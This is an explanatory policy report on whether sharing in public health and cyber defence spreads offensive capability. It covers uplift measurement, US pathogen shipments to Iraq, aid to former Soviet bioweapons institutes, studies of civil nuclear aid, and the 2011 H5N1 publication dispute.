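# Whether cooperation on health and cyber defence spreads offensive capability in biology and hacking

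## What counts as a capability leak, and how one could be shown

To prevent disease and protect computers, states, companies and scientists share germ samples, genetic data, research findings, details of software flaws and, more recently, access to AI models. A capability leak happens when this cooperation leaves another party better able to attack than it would otherwise have been. The party might be a foreign government, a criminal group or one employee of a partner laboratory. Governments and scientists have argued for decades about how often leaks happen and how much they add to anyone's ability to do harm.

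The question is hard because attack and protection draw on much of the same knowledge. A vaccine designer has to know how a germ gets past the immune system, and so does someone who wants the vaccine to fail. An intruder looks for the same flaws in a program that a defender wants to repair. Such knowledge is called dual-use because it can serve both protection and harm. (The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* begins with a broader meaning of the term, technology with both military and civilian uses.) Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, found no "bright lines" between biological information that could only do harm and information that anyone can safely have. A harmless-looking discovery about how a common medicine works might help an attacker, and an alarming discovery might lead to a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes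 the same problem in software. An AI system that finds flaws quickly helps whoever runs it, but a developer who makes it refuse all such requests also hampers the people doing repairs.

States also cannot simply stop sharing. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary of the 1972 treaty by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists both a duty to prevent the development of biological weapons on a state's territory (Article IV) and a duty to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes (Article X). A government that withheld everything an enemy might misuse would have trouble reconciling that with Article X.

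### Terms from biology and computer security

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Scientists do it to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP. The dispute is over work that makes pathogens more dangerous. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines this narrower category as work that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven listed outcomes, such as easier spread, and that could also seriously harm society. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that they could obstruct the response to future outbreaks.

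Sequence data is an organism's genetic code written out as text, so anyone can copy and send it like any other file. Many pathogen sequences are already online. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* disputes the assumptions behind the common fear that these files, together with cheaper made-to-order DNA, make dangerous work possible for amateurs.

In computing, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and a zero-day is one that has no fix yet. Some reports only warn that a flaw exists, while others include proof-of-concept code, which shows that the flaw can be exploited. Defenders use this code to test their protections. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, and the public hears only after a fix or a set delay. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC, a long-established US centre that mediates between finders and makers, says the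 two sides usually agree on the date and leave the proof of concept out of the announcement to slow down attackers. Specialists still disagree about when to release a report, how much detail to include and who should receive it, according to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

### What partners hand over

The things that pass between partners differ a good deal in whether the giver can ever take them back.

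| What passes | For example | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | A bacterial strain from a culture collection | Rarely, since living material multiplies |
| Data | Genome sequences, lists of software flaws | No |
| Written findings | A paper or laboratory report | No |
| Hands-on skill | Training at a partner's bench | No, but it is hard to pass on at all |
| Software tools | A security testing program | Rarely; a licence can lapse while a copy survives |
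| AI model, hosted by its developer | An account on the developer's servers | Yes, for future use |
| AI model, downloaded | A file of model weights | No |
| Money | A research grant | Only what the partner has not yet spent |
| Buildings | A high-containment laboratory | No; the funder can only stop further support |

Information is the clearest case of a capability leak. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers want controls on certain infectious-disease data because nobody can recall a file from the open web.

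With AI models, the answer depends on where the model runs. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, tighten its filters or close an account, though the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced. Once users have the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they can copy, modify and pass on the model out of the developer's sight, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends opening access in stages, so that developers and defenders can see what happens before the irrevocable one.

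Hands-on skill differs from everything else in the table because it is hard to pass on, even in person. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, interviewed staff at the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, about a delicate procedure with large pieces of DNA. One researcher worked beside the institute's expert, at the same bench and with the same materials, but got 20 successful results to the expert's 2,000. Another scientist, after six years in a New York laboratory, could not repeat his own work when he returned home to Belgium. If skill passes this poorly between willing colleagues working side by side, it passes even less well through a published paper. This makes shared documents somewhat less worrying, but it is a reason to look more closely at long visits and joint laboratory work. AI systems may change the picture by coaching people through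 practical problems, though *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes sharply between helping someone describe an experiment and helping them carry it out.

Money and buildings are easy to overlook because they contain no knowledge. The U.S. government now counts building or renovating high-containment laboratories as life sciences research, so grants for this work fall under the same rules as grants for experiments.

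### Uplift, and how to state it

Uplift is the chance that someone succeeds at a task with a given aid, minus the chance that they succeed without it.

*uplift = P(success with the aid) − P(success without the aid)*

"Without the aid" means with the best substitute the person could find, such as a textbook, a search engine or another supplier. Almost any aid would look dangerous if it were compared with having no help.

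In an invented example, a group has a 5% chance of carrying out some attack with what it can already get, and a 6% chance after a partner shares a data set with it. The uplift is one percentage point, which is a 20% relative rise. A reader who sees only one of these figures may badly misjudge the case, because a 20% relative rise adds ten percentage points to a starting chance of 50% but only a hundredth of a point to a starting chance of 0.05%. The number of groups trying also matters. If a hundred such groups each made one attempt, the shared data would raise the expected number of successful attacks from five to six.

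Researchers use both measures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides one chance by the other, which would give 1.2 in the example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the existing risk from the risk once an AI assistant is available, and also allows risk to mean expected deaths or financial losses. Organisations also differ on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance, the British government's AI safety institute uses the word in connection with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another. The same paper proposes that claims follow a standard form, stating which people improved, at which task, with what access, by how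 much, compared with what, and over what period. A claim that some exchange "gave" a rival a weapon needs to state the same things.

### The four questions

The same four questions apply to a vial of bacteria, a grant and a password to an AI model:

1. Did the shared thing reach the other party?
2. Did it carry offensive value?
3. Would the party have had it by then anyway?
4. Has the party used it to attack or to build a weapon, or is it likely to?

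Iraq in the 1980s is a good case to test them on, because the paperwork survived. Fox News' *U.S. First Aided Iraq With Biological Samples* described how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes, sent disease-causing strains to Iraqi institutions. The article drew on a 1994 Senate committee report and later government records. Iraq said it needed the strains for medical research. The exports were legal, and a Commerce Department programme approved them.

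Surviving invoices confirm the deliveries. One 1986 shipment went to the University of Baghdad, which UN inspectors later concluded was a front for the weapons programme. That shipment clearly had offensive value, since Iraq admitted to the United Nations that it had made weapons from all three kinds of bacteria in it. The CDC also sent material for making a vaccine against one toxin. Even this protective material had offensive value, because Jonathan Tucker, a former UN inspector, pointed out that such a vaccine would be useful to anyone working on the toxin as a weapon.

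It is much less certain whether Iraq would have got the strains anyway. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) estimated that some fifteen hundred culture collections worldwide hold, exchange and sell microbes, and saw security risks in roughly a third of them, so another seller might well have filled the order. The invoices establish that a health exchange supplied a weapons programme, but not whether another seller would have done so. They therefore can't establish the uplift, which is how much weaker the programme would have been without American strains, and nobody has measured it.

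Because the question about substitutes includes the words "by then", its answer depends on timing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts freely downloadable AI models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A partner with early access to a closed model therefore gets a head start of very roughly that length. A few months could be decisive for an intruder trying to exploit a software flaw before the developer fixes it. They would matter far less to a weapons laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye cite one Soviet project that took 20 years and teams at three institutes.

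The answer also depends on who the other party is. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably know an easy discovery already or will soon make it themselves, so sharing it does little harm. If they are many and unskilled, sharing even an easy discovery may give most of them something they would never have found alone. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which supplying the hardest missing piece does the most damage. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, applies similar reasoning to AI. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, measures uplift against an actor's existing skills and adds that AI design tools become most dangerous when the actor can also get materials across borders and faces weak laboratory oversight.

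### Theft, accidents and open publication

People often use the word "leak" for three other things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

A spy who copies files from a vaccine laboratory gains a capability, but this is theft, because no partner chose to share it. Better security would help prevent it, but choosing partners more strictly would not. A laboratory accident releases a germ without making anyone better at attacking. The U.S. government distinguishes biosecurity, which guards against theft, misuse and diversion, from biosafety, which guards against unintended exposure or release. Of these risks, the closest to a capability leak is diversion, in which a partner lawfully receives something and uses it for another purpose, as with Iraq's strains.

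Open publication gives a finding to everyone at once, so there is no recipient to vet, and anything held back must be held back before release. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a hazardous technique, even if everyone else has shown restraint. Publication still belongs with the other cases when the research began as a cooperative effort for public health. The four questions apply to it, though the one about delivery becomes trivial.

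The categories can overlap in practice. A laboratory may share data with an honest partner, and a third country may then steal the data by breaking into the partner's computers. A fair account of the damage has to consider both the cooperation and the theft.

### Why few known cases prove little

Anyone who turns a health exchange into a weapons project has good reason to hide it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, recounts that UN inspectors spent eight years on Iraq's programme and still could not say how much of its biological arsenal remained. They suspected that Iraq had produced two to four times what it declared. Governments also classify much of what they know, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes about states' use of AI. The shipments to Iraq took most of a decade to appear in a Senate report.

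The absence of known leaks can be weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose five leaks have happened and each has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. The chance that the public has heard of none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a clean record would be the most likely outcome despite the five leaks. A clean record is stronger evidence where misuse leaves traces. An intruder who exploits a shared software flaw on thousands of machines will probably alert some of the owners, while a strain kept in a freezer would go unnoticed.

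Harmless sharing is often hidden too. Exchanges that end in a better test or a repaired program seldom make news, and companies keep many of them confidential. Without a count of all exchanges, even a complete list of leaks would not give a rate. Scientists sometimes hide risky results as well. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and never published. A rise in recorded cyberattacks after an exchange is not enough to show a leak, because it may also come from an unrelated cause or from defenders getting better at noticing attacks.

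## Earlier programmes: aid to former Soviet laboratories and civil nuclear assistance

In the former Soviet Union, the United States and its partners paid people who had already built a biological weapons programme, whereas Iraq was still building its own when it obtained bacteria abroad. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an enterprise that passed for a civilian drug maker. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, puts the programme at about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff in the late 1980s, based on figures from Biopreparat's former deputy chief.

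Russia renounced the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and cut its institutes' funding. At the State Research Center for Applied Microbiology in Obolensk, the annual budget fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Many senior scientists told GAO's auditors that they earned $40 to $80 a month. American officials feared that some of them would sell their skills to Iran or to a terrorist group.

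Estimates of how many people posed this danger varied widely. An official of the Moscow centre that handed out many of the grants told GAO that there might be 5,000 senior weapons scientists and another 10,000 people with relevant skills. The Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense* cites Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who thought that roughly 100 people could make a biological weapon from beginning to end. It also cites the Moscow centre's first director, who put the number of people who posed a risk at about 25,000. By the end of 1999 American grants had reached some 2,200 people, which could have included all of Alibek's 100 but less than a tenth of the director's 25,000.

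### Grants in exchange for access

The money went through two main channels. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded in 1992, paid grants directly into scientists' bank accounts so that institutes could not divert them. The United States put about $8.5 million into 61 of its biotechnology projects between 1994 and 1999, many of them on vaccines or cleaning up pollution. The US Department of Energy's separate programme for research with commercial prospects spent $11.7 million on 53 biotechnology projects, none of which had led to a commercial product by the time of GAO's review. GAO had also found in 1999 that only about 37% of the programme's money reached the former Soviet institutes, while the rest went to American national laboratories and support for American industry.

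These sums were small. GAO later put total American spending on threat reduction in the former Soviet Union at $6.4 billion over about a decade.

The grants were meant to open the institutes to outsiders as well as to keep scientists away from hostile buyers. The 1972 treaty has no provisions for checking compliance. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on inspections in 1992, and inspectors saw some civilian sites, but Russia halted the visits in 1994, after which the grants gave outsiders another way to get access. An institute had to promise to do no offensive research and to have no dealings with countries of concern. American agencies reviewed each proposal for dual-use risks, the Moscow centre checked progress and accounts every quarter, and a Western scientist usually met the project's manager at least once a year. The centre also withheld its overhead payment to the institute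 until auditors had finished with the project.

Through this aid, the United States gained some access to more than 30 institutes. In January 2000 the Pentagon told Congress that it had "high confidence" that Biopreparat institutes such as Obolensk and Vector were not doing offensive work. Vector is a virology centre that holds one of the world's two authorised smallpox collections.

### The benefits and risks that GAO found

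GAO had some evidence that the grants worked. Officials at three of the six institutes its auditors visited said that countries of concern had approached them about questionable dual-use research, and that they had refused because of their promise. The State and Defense Departments said the programmes had kept at least 15 institutes from working with Iran and similar states, though the evidence is classified. The United States also paid $4 million to dismantle the world's largest anthrax production plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which is much easier to verify than a scientist's decision not to emigrate.

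The risks attracted more attention because the government now planned to spend about $220 million between 2000 and 2004. GAO warned that the money could keep Russia's old weapons institutes running and maintain or improve their scientists' offensive skills. Someone might also divert funds or do illicit work under cover of an American project. Money spent as intended could also do harm if it freed Russian funds for institutes that Americans could not enter. The most sensitive part of the plan was $36 million for joint research on dangerous pathogens, meant to improve American defences.

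The aid passed very little knowledge of biological weapons from the United States to the former Soviet scientists. Several Defense Department officials and Biopreparat's former deputy chief told GAO that these scientists were at least 20 years ahead of the United States in understanding such weapons. The main danger was that American money would preserve a capability that might otherwise have decayed, by keeping together teams whose hands-on skill would help anyone who later wanted a weapon.

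The uplift therefore depends on what the scientists would have done without the grants. A grant preserved an offensive skill inside Russia if the scientist would otherwise have left the field, but it prevented a leak if the scientist would have gone to work for Iran. Institute officials said that most scientists who had left were in the United States or Europe, while the former deputy chief and press reports identified some who had moved to countries of concern. Nobody could count the scientists who would have left to work on weapons if they had not received a grant.

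GAO's auditors could tour laboratories, interview staff, read project plans and examine classified material, but they did not test whether the safeguards worked. No American officials, including the auditors, could enter at least four institutes run by Russia's Ministry of Defence, and officials conceded that no safeguard would stop a scientist from later taking skills or results there. Stationing an American scientist inside an institute would allow closer supervision but cost about $250,000 a year, and the Pentagon thought such postings might eventually take half of its joint research budget. Russia had not yet agreed to them.

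The three departments in charge answered that abandoning the institutes would be more dangerous than funding them. The Acronym Institute (2000) reported that Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted Congress to look carefully for unintended consequences. Both positions were reasonable on the public evidence, since the best proof of benefit was secret and any misuse would most likely have been hidden.

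### The 2007 review and the end of cooperation with Russia

The programme grew anyway. The Pentagon's share alone cost more than $430 million in fiscal years 1998 to 2007, according to the National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007), a study Congress requested from the US National Academies. By then the work covered six countries and had changed considerably. About 63% of the money had gone on laboratory safety and security and a network for detecting outbreaks. Joint research took 14.5%, and almost three-quarters of the research money went to American organisations. Dismantling weapons sites took only 3.5%, though that paid for the work at Stepnogorsk and for destroying 150 tons of anthrax agent buried on an island in the Aral Sea.

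The Pentagon worried that Russia would misuse the results of joint research on dangerous pathogens. The National Research Council's committee was "unaware of any indications of such misuse". Its members had watched projects first-hand for a decade and taken part in annual reviews of the research, and in 2007 the committee held discussions with more than 100 specialists and officials in the six countries. People with that much contact would have had a fair chance of noticing an idle laboratory or missing equipment, but much less chance of noticing that someone had used a finding at a military site, which the committee thought foreigners were unlikely to get into. The committee was also close to the programme it was judging, and worked under contract to the agency that ran it.

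The National Research Council committee recommended strong and sustained support, but it also wanted planners to weigh the health benefits of the Pentagon's planned national reference laboratories against the chance that a future government would misuse them. The laboratories might cost $60 million each, and some would have high-containment rooms.

In Russia the partners no longer trusted each other. By 2007 the Pentagon had cut its joint research there to smallpox and planned to end almost everything else, while Russian officials suspected its motives. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Biological Threat Reduction Engagement with the Russian Federation, 1996-2013* (2022), funding ended for Obolensk in 2005, for Vector in 2011, and for four other institutes in 2013. In 2010 President Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the Moscow centre, though the centre stayed open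 for several more years. Russia's invasion of Crimea in 2014 ended the remaining cooperation. By then the Pentagon's own programme had spent more than $100 million in Russia and worked with about 400 scientists.

The visits had depended on the projects, so the United States lost its access when the cooperation ended. Russia kept the new equipment, the better-guarded laboratories and whatever the scientists had learned.

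### What the nuclear studies found

The Soviet case is a single programme whose most important parts are closed to outsiders, so nobody could calculate a rate of leaks from it. Civil nuclear aid has a much longer record. Dozens of states have received training or reactors since the 1950s, and historians know fairly well which of them later sought a bomb.

A statistical analysis in *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that states which received civil nuclear aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This held even for aid that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and urged suppliers to reconsider their programmes.

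Other researchers found similar patterns with narrower kinds of help. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow of technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear work. Brown and Kaplow linked aid with the fuel cycle, meaning the processing of nuclear material before and after its use in a reactor, to a higher likelihood of weapons programmes. Matthew Kroenig found a link with "sensitive" assistance, which covers only bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

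Kroenig was also among four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *International Security*, in an exchange titled *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Much policy depends on which kinds of aid raise the risk of proliferation. If the risk comes mainly from a few sensitive technologies, suppliers can refuse to share those and go on training engineers. But if ordinary training adds to the risk too, as Fuhrmann found, a short list of banned items will not be enough.

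Miller instead asked whether states that build nuclear power stations are more likely to build nuclear weapons. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, using about 6,200 observations. He then examined how many weapons programmes succeeded and how well American intelligence and sanctions had worked against them.

| Comparison | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working power reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
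| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the state faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The top two rows show opposite results because weapons programme starts are so rare. Miller's percentages imply only about 15 starts in the whole period, with one in a country with a working power reactor and about four in countries with a reactor either working or under construction. A few cases can therefore change the result substantially. Iran is one of them, and its reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, the raw link in the second row shrinks and is no longer close to statistical significance.

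Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for differences such as wealth, industry and military threats. No estimate of the effect was statistically significant, and seven were negative. In the model that counted reactors under construction and allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, an energy programme multiplied the odds of seeking a bomb by 1.4. That would raise a yearly chance of 0.2% to about 0.28%. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven.

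Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power because there are so few cases. His results are evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a modest one, and even a modest rise in the number of nuclear-armed states would matter.

Miller disagrees with Fuhrmann less than the two titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, and more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements related to nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller counted only reactors under construction or in operation. He accepts that agreements and technical aid may raise the odds of a weapons programme, but thinks large energy programmes differ because they come with stronger political restraints.

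One restraint on weapons work is visibility, because reactors and foreign contracts give inspectors and spies something to watch. American agencies underestimated weapons programmes much less often when the country also had an energy programme, but they overestimated them more often, so the extra attention made the agencies more suspicious without making them much more accurate. Miller could use only declassified assessments, which may not be typical. Dependence on foreign fuel is the other restraint. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure over their nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to give way because the United States controlled its reactor fuel.

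These restraints can fail. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that later made material for bombs. India and Pakistan justified similar facilities in the same way, and the United States waived sanctions on both when it considered other interests more important.

### The selection problem

A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors and training, so nuclear aid and weapons can be correlated even if the aid has no effect.

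An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 10 of 100 states secretly want a bomb. Eight of those 10 receive civil nuclear aid, as do 32 of the other 90. Half of the states that want a bomb start a weapons programme, whether or not they received aid, and no other state does. So 4 of the 40 aided states (10%) start a programme, compared with 1 of the 60 unaided states (1.7%). Aid appears to make a weapons programme six times as likely, although it has no effect in this example.

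France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after they had started seeking weapons. Seeking civil nuclear aid for military reasons did not guarantee a military result, however. Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, but came to depend so heavily on American technology that a weapons programme would have crippled its energy plans.

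*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used data on more than 2,000 agreements between 1950 and 2000 to show that suppliers also choose their partners, using nuclear aid to strengthen allies and court their enemies' enemies. Democracies also favoured other democracies. These preferences could bias a comparison of recipients and non-recipients in either direction. A protected ally may feel little need for its own bomb, while an enemy's enemy probably has dangerous neighbours and may badly want one.

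Miller tried to reduce the problem by comparing reactors in one year with weapons programmes that began the next, and by allowing for military disputes, rivalries and alliances. This helps with differences researchers can measure, but it cannot account for a secret intention that a government has held for ten years. A clean test would require assigning nuclear aid at random, which nobody is going to do.

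Selection was even stronger in the aid to former Soviet laboratories, because the United States chose many of the recipients for their past work on weapons. Offensive skill at an institute that received grants is therefore almost no evidence of what the grants added.

### How far the nuclear results apply to data and software

The selection problem applies to any form of sharing. A group planning an attack may seek out useful data or software, and its later success would not prove that it succeeded because of the shared material.

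Miller's reassuring result is much harder to apply to biology and hacking, because the restraints behind it depend on physical supply. When he wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. Customers had to keep buying fuel, and suppliers could refuse to sell it. Someone who has copied a genome sequence or the details of a software flaw needs nothing more from the giver, and spy satellites cannot detect the copy.

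Other governments would also have less time to respond to someone exploiting an unrepaired software flaw than to a nuclear weapons programme, which they may have years to find and apply pressure against. Threatening to cut off fuel for power stations would have little effect on a criminal group.

Fuhrmann's finding about training may be more relevant, since training transfers knowledge. But a trained nuclear engineer still needs uranium or plutonium, and a biologist with a sequence file still needs materials and laboratory skill. For some attacks on computers, information is most of what the attacker lacks, so sharing it could add more to offensive capability than one would expect from the nuclear figures.

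An AI model that stays on its developer's servers is more like reactor fuel, because the developer can still cut off a customer's access. This gives the developer some of the leverage that Washington had over Taiwan, but only if somebody notices the misuse. In the nuclear cases, governments had inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect misuse.

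## The 2011 bird flu papers: publishing research done for public health

A scientific journal, unlike a supplier of reactor fuel, has no leverage over its readers once it has published a result. In December 2011 the United States tried to keep the details of two papers on H5N1 bird flu from being published, but gave up about three months later.

H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Nearly all had caught the virus from poultry, because it does not pass easily between humans. Nobody knew whether it ever could. Governments would have more reason to spend money on H5N1 vaccines and drugs, rather than on other threats, if it could.

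The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to find out. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that NIH commissioned Fouchier's work to support the US pandemic flu plan. Both groups produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people in flu research. NIH did not realise that the results might be dangerous until Kawaoka had submitted his group's paper to the British journal *Nature* and Fouchier had submitted his to the American journal *Science*.

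### The advisory board changes its mind

The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye recall that the board had quickly backed the publication of work on the 1918 flu virus in 2005. This time its members unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details needed to repeat the work. In a joint article, the members called this an unprecedented step for the life sciences. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article and the official statements.

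The health department passed on the recommendation on 20 December 2011, but only as advice, since it had no power over either journal. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals agreed in principle, if the government found a way to get the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers suspended this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

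In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security and concluded that withholding the details was "not viable". Nobody could build a system for distributing them quickly enough, and because the methods were familiar, a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details. The group preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. Its members came mostly from public health and flu research, so they were probably better judges of the benefits than of the security risks.

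The American board met again on 29 and 30 March, with revised papers and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised data would not help anyone do harm in the near term, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to an attacker, and that its health benefits were unlikely to arrive soon.

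The votes reflected a change in the board's options as well as its view of how dangerous the details were. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that officials had told the board it would not be possible to share the details with only some people. The members therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Michael Osterholm, who dissented, complained about how NIH had handled the second review, and NIH denied slanting the agenda, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

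### Why nobody could restrict the details

To restrict distribution, somebody had to decide who counted as a legitimate flu researcher in any country with a stake in the results, and no organisation had a system for doing so. The Congressional Research Service lists other unsolved problems. Someone had to store the details, vet researchers who entered the field later and penalise anyone who passed the material on. It was also unclear what would happen when an approved reader wanted to publish work that built on the withheld parts.

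American policy had no category for such material. A 1985 presidential directive left basic research either open or classified, and classifying these papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out. Any US agency that stored the details might also have had to release them, because freedom-of-information law requires agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies.

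Export law made restricted sharing harder still, because it was stricter about sending a paper to a few trusted laboratories than about publishing it to the world. American rules exempt basic research from export controls only if the scientists share their results openly. Both groups lost that exemption when they agreed to hold back details, and they could no longer speak freely to colleagues abroad. The foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the new drafts only under special licences from the American and Dutch governments, and they had to return their paper copies afterwards.

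Restricting publication could also have cut off the supply of viruses. Flu laboratories depend on samples from the countries where outbreaks occur, and a 2011 WHO agreement promises those countries a share of the benefits from research on the samples. A government might stop sending samples if it could not see the findings.

### A manuscript as a controlled export

The Dutch government had a legal tool that the Americans lacked. EU Regulation 428/2009 requires a licence to send certain dual-use technology outside the European Union, and highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses are on its list. Because *Science* is an American journal, the government treated sending it the manuscript as an export. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) says that no European government had previously required a licence to submit a paper to a journal. The maximum penalty for submitting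 without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (Van der Bruggen, 2015) says that the American controversy had surprised the Dutch government, which saw no other instrument it could use.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. On 23 April 2012 the government held a meeting of thirty experts, including officials from Indonesia and Vietnam, as it later told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2012). Fouchier then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April.

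Erasmus still wanted the courts to rule that Fouchier had never needed an export licence. The export regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's priority was to stop weapons from spreading. The court found that the study went beyond known methods and that making the virus airborne was a practical goal. It also held that individual researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

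Journals like *Science* want new results, and the court treated the journal's interest in the paper as a sign of novelty. The ruling was awkward for Fouchier's supporters, who said the paper would give an attacker little because its methods were already well known. Fouchier warned in CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* that hundreds of papers a year across the EU would now need licences. He also pointed out that H7N9, another bird flu virus, was not on the list.

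In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding whether the research was basic. Erasmus had suffered no loss, because it had received its licence, so the lower court should not have heard the case. To get a ruling on whether such research is basic, a scientist would presumably have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution. The government told parliament that the ruling left its export controls in place and that researchers must check whether they need a licence before publishing (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2015). Van der Bruggen thought the legal basis was still unclear. Ten years later, Héau (2025) still described difficulties in applying export controls to universities and research institutes.

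Enemark proposed a licence for scientists to send sensitive findings to named recipients, an early form of the managed access that some institutions have since tried. He also wanted to share the findings with diplomats from every state in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse the sender of running a secret weapons programme. His scheme might have kept the details from amateurs, but most of the world's governments would have received them.

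### The arguments for and against publication

The main health argument for publishing gain-of-function results is early warning. If laboratories know which changes help a virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from birds and people. Fouchier said such a warning could help health workers stop an outbreak, or at least give them extra months to test vaccines and drugs. Publication also lets other scientists check the work and build on it.

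Early warning is useful only if someone is watching for a new virus and can respond to it. Paul Keim, the American board's chairman, doubted that existing surveillance would catch one in time or that the available vaccines and drugs could stop it. The six dissenters added that a virus in nature might change in other ways, so a list of changes found in the laboratory could divert attention from the ones that mattered. Kawaoka himself suggested looking for dangerous traits rather than particular genetic changes.

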